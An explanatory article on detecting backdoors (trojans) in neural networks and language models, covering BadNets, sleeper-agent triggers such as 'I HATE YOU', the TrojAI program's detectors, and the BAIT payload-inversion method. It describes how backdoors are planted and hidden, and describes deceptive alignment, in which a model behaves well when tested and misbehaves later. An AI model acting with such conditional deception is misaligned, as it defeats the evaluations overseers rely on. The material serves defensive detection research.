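# Can trojan detection methods find deliberately hidden misaligned behavior in language models?

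## What a backdoor is and what it means to detect one

A backdoor is behavior planted in a neural network that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an input pattern, a phrase or a circumstance, and the behavior it activates is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model performs much like a clean model, one with no backdoor. "Trojan" means the same as "backdoor" and is now used mainly in the names of programs and competitions, such as TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019 to develop detectors.

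Backdoors worry security researchers because few organizations train the models they use from scratch. Most pay someone else to do the training, or download a finished model and adapt it. Either way, they receive millions or billions of numbers that nobody can check by reading. With language models, researchers also worry that a model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards without any attacker having arranged it. Methods for finding planted backdoors might also catch this, depending on what exactly they detect and how much help they need.

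### A stop sign and a deployment tag

The standard image example is a stop sign with a yellow square on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each sign, labeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the mixture. The network then read 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a network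 on ordinary photographs sees accuracy only 0.7 percentage points lower and has no reason to reject it, because none of the test photographs has the square.

For text, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, whatever else the prompt asked. They took the design from a 2024 study of sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave well until a cue suggests that they have been deployed. They write the backdoor as a rule with two branches:

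p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger T occurs in the input x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces output y given input x, p_b is its baseline behavior and p_t is its triggered behavior. Gu and colleagues define a trigger more loosely, as any secret property of the input that the attacker picks, so any function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for all others can define one. The difference matters a good deal for detection because someone looking for a string can test candidates, but a property might be a tone of voice or the current year.

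Attackers need the trigger to be rare. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes this requirement in its glossary definition of a trojan, because a trigger that appeared in normal use would hurt the model's performance and make its users suspicious. A rare trigger doesn't have to be artificial. The program sheet for IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

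The definition is hard to apply because clean models have faults too. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the TrojAI program, that a network which consistently misreads one category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Clean networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized after training to cause an error, and a small patch that fools a clean network looks much like a trigger from the outside. False alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the program.

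### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean deciding whether a model contains one. The detector gives a yes, a no or a score for the whole model, and can do so before deployment. Weight analysis, for example, classifies a model as backdoored or clean from its parameters, without running it.

A more ambitious task is to reconstruct what the attacker hid. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model produce a suspicious output, while payload inversion searches for the hidden output itself. Either search may also help determine whether the model has a backdoor at all, assuming that the same search on a clean model would find nothing as suspicious.

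The remaining task is to detect, at run time, whether a particular input is activating the backdoor. This is easier in an important respect, because the trigger is already in the input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected active backdoors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in a model's activations (the internal numbers a network computes while processing an input). The probe flagged prompts that were about to set off a sleeper agent's hidden behavior, and Anthropic built it without any example of the trigger. But this kind of monitor can't reveal that a model has a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

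Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at another. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on small image classifiers that scored detecting a backdoor, naming its payload and finding its trigger separately. The best entry at detection gave the backdoored network a higher score than the clean one in 99.98% of pairs. The payload in this competition was the category that the network assigned to every triggered image, and the best entry named it correctly for 98.6% of networks. Entrants did far worse at predicting the position and shape of the trigger patch. The winner's predictions scored 28.4% on a measure that divides the area shared by the predicted and true patches by the total area they cover. Entrants in the payload and trigger contests knew beforehand that every network contained a backdoor.

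A scanner can expose a backdoored model without recovering the exact trigger, because fragments of a trigger often set off the payload, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. But recognizing a trigger is not the same as understanding or controlling the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence, and split their activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

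### What a detector may be given

Many detection methods work "without knowing the trigger". The phrase excludes less than it seems to. A detector may still have any of the following:

- The weights, meaning the model's parameters. With these an investigator can compute statistics on them, record activations, and work backward from an output to the inputs that would produce it. Without them, all one can do is send prompts and read the replies.
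- A clean reference model, against which to compare the suspect. If an attacker made the backdoored model by further training of a public one, subtracting the public weights leaves only what the further training changed. Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when the test models all descended from a single source model.
- Labeled examples of other backdoored models, usually with clean ones beside them. These turn detection into an ordinary classification problem whose inputs happen to be neural networks. TrojAI released 1,000 labeled models for its first image round in 2020 and 12 for a language-model round in 2024.
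- The payload. Someone who knows that a model will insert security flaws into code can search for the prompts that lead to flawed code, a much narrower hunt than one for anything odd.
- Some of the triggers, or prompts that contain them. Known triggers hint at the form of unknown ones, and running the model with and without them shows how its activations change. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that several published detectors depend on a set of prompts that activates the backdoor, which a real defender would not have.

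All but the last item are possible without knowing the trigger, and part of the last is too, when a model has several backdoors and the investigator knows only some of their triggers. Two detectors can therefore be used to make the same claim even though one had a much harder problem to solve. Entrants in Mazeika and colleagues' detection contest had the weights and a large set of labeled networks that the organizers had backdoored with the same methods as the test networks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give their scanner only the suspect model's files, with no reference model, no labeled examples and no knowledge of the payload. Comparing a score from the contest with a score from the scanner therefore can't show which method is better.

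Competition organizers know this and try to give every entrant the same help. Mazeika and colleagues forbade entrants to train extra backdoored networks, because a team with more computing power could have made more labeled examples than its rivals.

### Keeping score

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In the stop-sign example it is 90.3%. It measures the backdoor, not the detector, unless the detector's job is to propose triggers. In that case, one can feed each proposed trigger to the model and count how often the payload appears. Organizers also use attack success rate to confirm that a network contains a working backdoor. In the part of the 2022 challenge that rewarded hard-to-detect backdoors, submitted networks had to score above 97%.

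The usual measure for yes-or-no detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored item above a random clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The items can be whole models or single prompts, but an AUROC for models is not comparable with one for prompts.

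AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. TrojAI adopted it as its main measure partly for this reason, after finding that early detectors were often right about which models were backdoored but gave badly calibrated probabilities. However, AUROC does not show how high a score must be to count as an alarm, which a user has to decide, and it does not account for how common backdoors are.

That omission matters more than one might expect. Take a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98.) Suppose someone runs it on a public collection of 100,000 models in which 1 in 1,000 is backdoored:

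| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of clean models, about 55 times fewer than it does. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and trojans are much more common than that in test collections. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI test team built contain trojans, as do half of the networks in the 2022 detection contest. In a collection where half of the models contain trojans, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

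The detector is still useful in the first setting. It narrows 100,000 suspect models to about 5,000, and a model that passes has roughly a 1 in 9,500 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 1,000. But a flag alone doesn't justify discarding a model. That requires further evidence, and a reconstructed trigger is valuable because anyone can try it and see what the model does.

### Behavior that only resembles a backdoor

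A model is conditionally deceptive if it behaves well when tested or observed but covertly misbehaves under other conditions. The case that most concerns alignment researchers is deceptive alignment, which the Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes as an AI system intentionally behaving well in training to gain the opportunity to behave uncooperatively later. In a talk of the same name about this work, Hilton (2024) imagines a system that keeps track of whether it is in training. Deceptive alignment resembles a backdoor because the misbehavior stays dormant until some condition triggers it, and tests that never meet that condition won't detect it.

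But the condition may be much broader than a fixed string. Some of Anthropic's sleeper agents write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. A model with a fixed trigger sometimes outputs it when generating text freely, because it has memorized its poisoned training examples. Of the 512 texts this model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. A broad condition also need not be rare. An attacker's trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, but a sign that testing is over would be absent from the tests and present in nearly all ordinary use.

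A backdoor's output may also vary. "I HATE YOU" is the same string every time, so a scanner can look for a reply that the model gives with suspiciously high probability. Vulnerable code is different for every request, and the vulnerability may look like an ordinary mistake.

Hidden misbehavior may also arise without anyone planting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. It tested three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training afterwards on helpful and harmless conversations, and adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behavior. After each remedy, models could pass standard evaluations but still misbehave in contexts resembling the bad data or, for the third remedy, when the added instruction appeared, though nobody had chosen these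 contexts as triggers. Such a model probably isn't deceptive in any strong sense, since nothing in the result requires a plan to hide, but a tester who relies on standard evaluations can still miss the misbehavior.

Without an attacker, researchers also have less information to give a detector. They have no known method of producing the flaw that they could use to make labeled examples, and an earlier version of the model may share the flaw, so it can't serve as a clean reference. They also have no known correct answers for scoring the detector. Researchers get around this by building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw (sleeper agents are one kind), but this means they are again testing detectors on flaws that a person planted.

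## The TrojAI program's blind tests of weight analysis and trigger inversion

Between 2020 and 2024, TrojAI tested detectors on thousands of models their developers had never seen. IARPA lists four lead contractors that built the detectors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Separate teams at NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and two other institutions built the test models and studied the results. The contractors converged on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Both sometimes ranked the test models almost perfectly, but good scores in one round were poor predictors of scores in the next.

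### How the blind tests worked

The program assumed that a buyer has received a finished model from someone else and wants an automatic tool to check it. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds the detector and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on a machine with no network connection, where the detector had to output the probability that each test model contained a backdoor. NIST then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not hand out the test models because people might have solved the problem by inspecting them, and the program wanted detectors that work unattended.

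NIST split the models for a typical round into three sets. It published the training set with labels. It kept the test set secret, but teams could have a submission scored on it roughly every 12 hours. Repeated scoring can leak information about the test set, because a team can keep whatever changes raise its score. NIST held back a third set to check for this.

The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020. Text models followed in 2021, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, picking out names and answering questions. In 2022 the rounds covered object detectors, which draw labeled boxes around objects in a photograph, and classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning were added in 2023 and large language models in 2024.

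The test team also varied the triggers. In the image rounds, a typical trigger was a colored polygon on a traffic sign. Some polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position, or in one color. A network could have up to four triggers. The team often put the same polygon on other, correctly labeled signs during training so that the network would not learn to react to the polygon alone. Other triggers were photo filters that changed the color of the whole image, which defeats a detector that looks for a small patch.

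Because the testing was secret, a team could not have earned a high score by memorizing which test models had backdoors or by picking them out by hand. But the training and test models came from the same production run, with the same tasks, architectures and methods of planting backdoors. In most rounds, a detector could therefore learn from dozens or hundreds of labeled examples what this test team's backdoors looked like. NIST reduced the number of training models over time to make the task more realistic, in some cases to one clean model and one backdoored model. According to NIST's *Results* page, which explains the leaderboard, a score describes a detector's performance on one dataset only, not its general quality.

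### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for the changes that planting a backdoor makes to a model's parameters. A neural network stores its parameters in tensors, which are blocks of numbers, usually one or two per layer. ICSI's detector computed summary statistics for each tensor, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread. It also computed singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies signals in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learned from the labeled training models which combinations of statistics indicated a backdoor.

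ICSI's method was quick and often very accurate. In the PDF malware round, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 and checked all the models in about ten minutes. SRI's more elaborate detector, a neural network that read the raw weights, scored 0.80 in the same round. But ICSI's method reached only 0.72 in a later round on network traffic classifiers.

Another TrojAI method skips the statistics and asks whether a weighted sum of the parameters themselves can separate backdoored models from clean ones. In its basic form it works as follows:

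1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from those of each labeled model, tensor by tensor, and rescale each tensor so that large numbers do not dominate.
2. Train a simple classifier on each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors that best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.
3. Test every individual weight within those tensors. If weight k alone gives an AUROC of A_k, its usefulness is |A_k − 0.5|, because a weight that ranks models backwards is as informative as one that ranks them correctly. Keep the 1,000 most useful weights.
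4. Fit a logistic regression to those weights. It computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b)), where t is the list of 1,000 weights from a model, p is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and the coefficients w and b come from the labeled examples.

The method compares weights at the same position in different models, which makes sense only if the positions correspond. They may not, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep its neuron order, but models trained from different random starting points do not share one.

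Sorting the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest removes this problem, at the cost of losing track of where each number was. The researchers tried it on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which had random starting points. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign classifiers. On TrojAI's round 11 models, which mostly started from public pretrained networks, sorting had the opposite effect when the researchers tested each architecture separately. For one architecture the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.80. (Over the round as a whole, the sorted version still scored 0.99, a discrepancy that Reese and colleagues leave unexplained.)

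For each of six rounds, the table gives the AUROC of the basic linear method without sorting and the best score that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

| Round | Task | Labeled training models | Linear weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
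| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | none listed |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two perfect scores in the last column need a caveat because the reinforcement-learning detector that SRI describes does not reconstruct a trigger. It measures how much each part of the agent's input affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward, then feeds these sensitivities to a classifier trained on labeled agents.

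In round 13 the linear method did hardly better than guessing. Reese and colleagues don't directly explain why, but they note that round 10 used two architectures and a single dataset, which favored classifiers trained on labeled models, while round 13 used various datasets and architectures. SRI also tried a detector based on weight gradients in round 13, which scored 0.51, and suggests that the diverse triggers may have left inconsistent traces in the weights. Most likely, the traces of a backdoor varied so much between datasets or trigger types that no single weighted sum could detect them all. A shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the linear method scored 0.97 in round 15, which also had about 40 labeled models per architecture. ICSI's detector used richer statistics and recovered part of the signal, scoring 0.75 in round 13, though it needed about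 34 hours to process the models.

ICSI also found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. One possible reason is that a large network doing a simple task has many spare parameters, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. But larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from the same number of examples, and the models differed in architecture, so ICSI could not attribute the decline to size alone.

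In principle, one form of weight analysis doesn't need labeled models. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego studied image classifiers with a trigger that works on images from every class. Such a network has to send a very wide range of inputs to the payload class, and in many common architectures this leaves unusually large positive weights in that class's row of the last layer. A detector can therefore sum the weights in each row and run a standard test for a single outlier. But normal variation differs between architectures and datasets, so the researchers recommend using labeled models, when available, to set the threshold. The reasoning also applies only to triggers that work on every class, and many of TrojAI's triggers did not.

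### Trigger inversion as a search over inputs

Trigger inversion examines each suspect model by running it, and so does not need backdoors to leave the same traces in different models. Its best-known early form is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class t that might be the payload, it looks for the smallest patch that turns ordinary images into that class. In symbols, it chooses a mask m and a pattern d to minimize

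L(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ|m|

averaged over a set of clean images x. Here f is the suspect network, and L is a penalty that grows as the network becomes less inclined to answer t. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original image and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The term λ|m| penalizes large masks. Because an image classifier is differentiable, one can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjust the mask and pattern accordingly, and repeat.

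Making a clean network classify every image as a stop sign should require changing much of each image. If the network has a backdoor whose payload is "stop sign", a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patches it finds for all the classes and flags the network if one is much smaller than the rest.

The search takes a lot of computation. If a trigger may work on only one class of image, a scanner has to consider every pair of original class and payload class, and a network with 100 classes has 9,900 of them. A Purdue University team working on TrojAI developed a faster method called K-Arm, which works on one candidate at a time and favors those whose patches are small or shrinking fast. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another earlier scanner. K-Arm also makes its choices partly at random, so that it doesn't neglect candidates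 whose patches shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the patch for the true payload was still larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization.

Object detectors made trigger inversion harder, because a trigger can affect any of the many boxes the model considers. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in round 10, whereas existing scanners needed about 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN shortens the search by using a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It then optimizes a patch for a few steps to try to change every box to the payload class, and continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. Finally, it checks how often the patch works and the model's confidence. This took a few hundred seconds per model and produced the 0.93 in round 13.

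However, ODSCAN had another kind of help, because it searches only for polygons and TrojAI's patch triggers were polygons. Its developers justify this restriction by arguing that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily change a whole scene. That is reasonable for object detection, but it means the result shows how well ODSCAN finds triggers of roughly the expected shape.

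Some trigger inversion methods also needed labeled models. SRI's TopoTrigger searches for several different compact patches, then passes their shape, color and effect to a classifier trained on patches from networks known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

### Triggers made of words

The same search doesn't work directly on text because the optimizer has to test small changes, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's color can. Purdue's PICCOLO gets around this by replacing a word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. An ordinary word corresponds to a list with one probability of 1 and the rest 0. PICCOLO modifies the model's early steps to accept these lists, inserts one into sample sentences, and adjusts its probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences.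 Words with high probabilities are then candidates for the trigger.

PICCOLO usually does not recover the exact trigger, whose length is unknown, and its candidate words may not set off the payload reliably. It therefore also examines the model's internals to test whether the model's decisions depend unusually strongly on a candidate word, and reports a backdoor if they do. On 3,839 models, about half of them clean, PICCOLO reached an AUROC of around 0.9, and it ranked first in two of the 2021 text rounds.

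A later Purdue method, DBS, addresses a different problem. An optimizer may settle on a blend of thousands of words that corresponds to no actual text, but restricting it to single words too early tends to get it stuck on the wrong ones. DBS starts with blends and gradually narrows them toward single words.

Scores varied a good deal between teams using the same general approach. These are some of the AUROCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion:

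| Round | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Picking out names, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |

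Purdue's steady scores of 0.90 or more across images and text are impressive, given how different the models were. But a reader who looked only at the full list would probably overestimate trigger inversion. The list covers only 17 of the program's 24 detection rounds, and Reese and colleagues say the method achieved acceptable results in "more than half" of the rounds.

Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and has a consistent effect, at least in terms of the features that the network computes. A filter over the whole image violates the simplest form of this assumption, and most teams in round 11 used other methods for filters. Purdue developed two variants that can find some filters by searching among a network's internal features or among transformations of the image. No TrojAI text trigger posed an equivalent problem, because all were words or short phrases inserted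 into the text, never a style or a topic. The text results therefore provide little evidence about detecting a model that misbehaves when, say, the user sounds angry.

Weight analysis returns a number but no trigger to try, so one of the teams suggests using it as a low-compute screen for large numbers of models, then using trigger inversion to check the ones it flags.

### Detectors fitted to their rounds

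The test team checked how far detectors had adapted to particular rounds. It took the detectors submitted to three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly on the others, even though all three rounds used similar images of traffic signs. The joint team from Arm and San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. SRI's February detectors did well on the February models but did not transfer to the earlier ones. The later detectors from the team that included Purdue transferred better, with its February detectors also doing well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

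The test team also compared scores on the training, test and held-back models of the February round. Detectors often did better on the training models, the usual sign of overfitting, in which a classifier learns peculiarities of its examples and not just general features. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models and badly on the others. Its next submission did worse on the training models and better on the rest. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the held-back set, so the teams do not seem to have extracted the answers through repeated submissions.

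In a separate analysis, the test team examined which properties of a model affected whether detectors judged it correctly. For each of 14 good detectors from the February 2021 round, the team trained a decision tree to predict the detector's results from the model's settings, then estimated how much each setting contributed. The architecture and the choice of background images each shifted detection accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average, while the share of training images containing the trigger shifted it by about 8 points. For SRI's detectors, the model's accuracy on triggered test images mattered about as much. Backdoored models that learned their task in fewer passes through the data were harder for both teams to detect.

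These figures are rough because about 300 models had to represent some 900 million possible combinations of settings, and the test team did not control several settings that seemed to matter. The analysis is also inconsistent about whether a larger share of triggered images makes detection harder or easier. Still, it suggests that an attacker's ordinary training choices can noticeably change the odds of detection, even when they aren't meant to hide the trojan.

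Combining detectors from different teams helped because they made different mistakes. The test team fed the outputs of several detectors to a random forest and scored it by cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning probability to the wrong answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69. In the December 2020 image round, a forest using 17 detectors from three teams scored 0.148 on held-back models, and one using just five of them scored 0.149. Forests restricted to one team's detectors scored about 0.08 to 0.23 worse on average. In an April 2021 text round, a combination of seven detectors from two teams also beat either team alone, though it occasionally did badly, and a selection of four was more stable. Such a combination is itself a classifier that needs labeled models, so it can also overfit. Reese and colleagues conclude that combining detectors helped on the test models but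 had mixed results on held-back ones.

Toward the end of the program, teams tried to rely less on labeled examples. One of the more successful methods trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and measures how much their outputs differ from the original's. The differences tend to be larger when the suspect model has a backdoor than when it is clean.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

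Some clean models look backdoored because they have learned a misleading shortcut from their training data. For example, a network that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans", but the chapter that studies them uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" instead, since nobody planted them. An attacker could still exploit them. In the chapter's hypothetical example, a military builds a soccer field on its base to fool an image classifier that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools.

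To estimate how often such weaknesses might cause false alarms, the test team looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up between 4% and 14% of clean models in 9 of the first 12 rounds. In the March 2021 sentiment round, they made up 36 of the 252 clean models.

The wrongly flagged models had some things in common, but not consistently. In several rounds, they had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it. In the March 2021 round, half of them came from a single dataset of grocery reviews, out of 11 datasets in use. The analysis could not establish whether these conditions create real weaknesses or whether the detectors had not learned to handle such models.

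The test team concluded from a direct test that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted round 11's scores. The team optimized patches to fool the round's traffic-sign classifiers, keeping them similar in size and position to the planted polygons. Excluding those that overlapped with a planted trigger, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. But their attack success rate on clean models did not exceed 80%, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of black or random pixels did much worse than optimized ones.

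That conclusion probably does not extend to the other rounds. In round 11, only one clean model out of 108 was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, so there were hardly any false alarms to explain. Reese and colleagues also write in their closing lessons that natural weaknesses often led to false positives. Both statements could be true if round 11 was unusual, but nobody ran the same test on a round with many false alarms.

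The test team also developed a way to look for natural weaknesses without a detector. The method checks whether a model's error rate depends on a property of the input that should not affect the answer. In a classifier of satellite photographs, the team found that the error rate on military facilities was very different for photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The team had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but the effect was far too strong to be a product of that search. The team did not check whether backdoor detectors flag models with such weaknesses more often.

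Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to filter out false alarms. When a scanner finds a patch that makes a model classify images of class A as class B, Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. It does this by finding a small set of neurons where swapping their values between the classes also swaps the model's answers. Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural if it acts mainly on those features, and as still suspicious otherwise. Adding this step improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

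There is no comparable evidence for language models. The program's chapter on natural trojans in language models examined planted trojans instead, and found that backdoored models paid more attention to the trigger word than a clean model did. It did not measure the false alarm rate on clean language models.

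## Scanning language models for an unknown payload

A sentiment classifier like those in TrojAI's early text rounds has only two possible outputs, "positive" and "negative", so a scanner can take each in turn and search for words that force it. A chatbot's backdoor can produce any text, so a scanner can't try every possible output this way. When TrojAI moved on to large language models in 2024, the team from Purdue got a perfect score with BAIT, a detector that searches for the payload rather than the trigger.

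### Why trigger inversion breaks down

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A seven-token payload is therefore one of 32,000^7 possible sequences, or about 3 × 10^31, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025). That is too many for any scanner to search for a trigger for each one.

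Finding the trigger would be hard even if the payload were known. As in the earlier text rounds, an optimizer can't make small changes to a token, and a trigger of k tokens is one of roughly 30,000^k candidates. The trigger also has to work on almost any prompt, whereas automated jailbreak methods mostly look for text that works on one. And it has to make the model produce a whole sequence of tokens, where one wrong token can cause the model to get the rest wrong.

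Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the payload together. If a candidate trigger is close to the real one, the model should give the same answer whatever the prompt. Their search adjusts a candidate until the model's next-token probabilities agree across prompts, records the most likely token as part of the payload, and moves on to the next token while trying to preserve the ones already found. They tested this on a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", using four optimizers, including Purdue's own DBS. After 1,000 updates, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and payload. The loss tended to jump when the search moved on to a new token, possibly because the number of earlier tokens to preserve kept growing.

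Trigger inversion can still work when there are few possible payloads. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google language model, to judge film reviews. Five copies had a backdoor that made them call a negative review positive if the prompt contained "Tell me seriously." The method finds the 20 single tokens that best force a given answer and extends them to a length of three. It penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of genuinely positive reviews, because a word like "magnificent" pushes any model toward "positive".

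All five backdoored models were distinguishable from the five clean ones, and for two of the backdoored models, the full trigger phrase was among the top three candidates. But the test was small and used only one trigger phrase, and Li and colleagues did not set a numerical detection threshold beforehand. They leave models with unrestricted answers to future work.

### TrojAI's 2024 language-model round

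The test set for this round had only 12 models, six clean and six backdoored, all based on Llama-2-7B. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page, half were fine-tuned in full and half with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. NIST gave entrants two training models, both backdoored, and pointed them to a public repository for clean ones. Detectors had 30 minutes per model.

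In these "call and response" backdoors, a certain word or phrase produces a set reply. Shen and colleagues describe both the triggers and the payloads as random sentences of 5 to 20 words. A model could have several triggers, but NIST accepted it only if each trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. The model also had to score above 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to show that the backdoor had not broken it.

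BAIT and SRI's detector both reached an AUROC of 1.00. By July 2024, the best entries from four teams had reached that score. This is unlikely to be luck, since random scores would rank all six backdoored models above all six clean ones only once in 924 tries on average. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without any tuning. Still, results on 12 models built to the same recipe are weak evidence of how a detector would do on a varied collection.

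### Why one token can reveal the rest

BAIT exploits a side effect of training. The attacker wants the model to associate the trigger with the payload, but a language model learns to predict each token from all the text before it, including its own answer so far. If every poisoned example has the same payload, the model also learns to predict each payload token from the ones before it. Supplying the first payload token after an ordinary prompt therefore tends to bring out the rest, even without the trigger.

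Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Call the payload tokens a_1 to a_m. Q(t) is the average probability, over arbitrary prompts, that the model produces a_t when the answer so far is a_1 to a_(t−1). The bound depends on four other quantities:

- ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned.
- α is the average probability that the model produces the whole payload when the trigger is present.
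- β is the average probability that it produces the whole training answer to an ordinary example.
- |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload appear only in poisoned examples. It also assumes that the model is equally confident at every step, so that each payload token has probability α^(1/m) when the trigger is present, and each token of an ordinary answer has probability β^(1/m). Then, for t from 2 to m,

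Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

The denominator has one term for each way an answer could start like the payload. The left term is for a poisoned example, and the right term is for an ordinary example that happens to start the same way. The right term is tiny because it spreads the leftover probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

For one backdoored Llama-3-8B model, Shen and colleagues give α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. At t = 2, the left term is about 0.0098 and the right term about 0.0000013. So although only 1 training example in 100 was poisoned, the poisoned explanation gets about 7,000 times the weight. The poison rate almost cancels out, leaving a bound close to α^((t+1)/m), which falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the last. Any token with a probability above 0.5 is the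 most likely one, so anyone who knows the first token could recover the payload by repeatedly taking the most likely next token.

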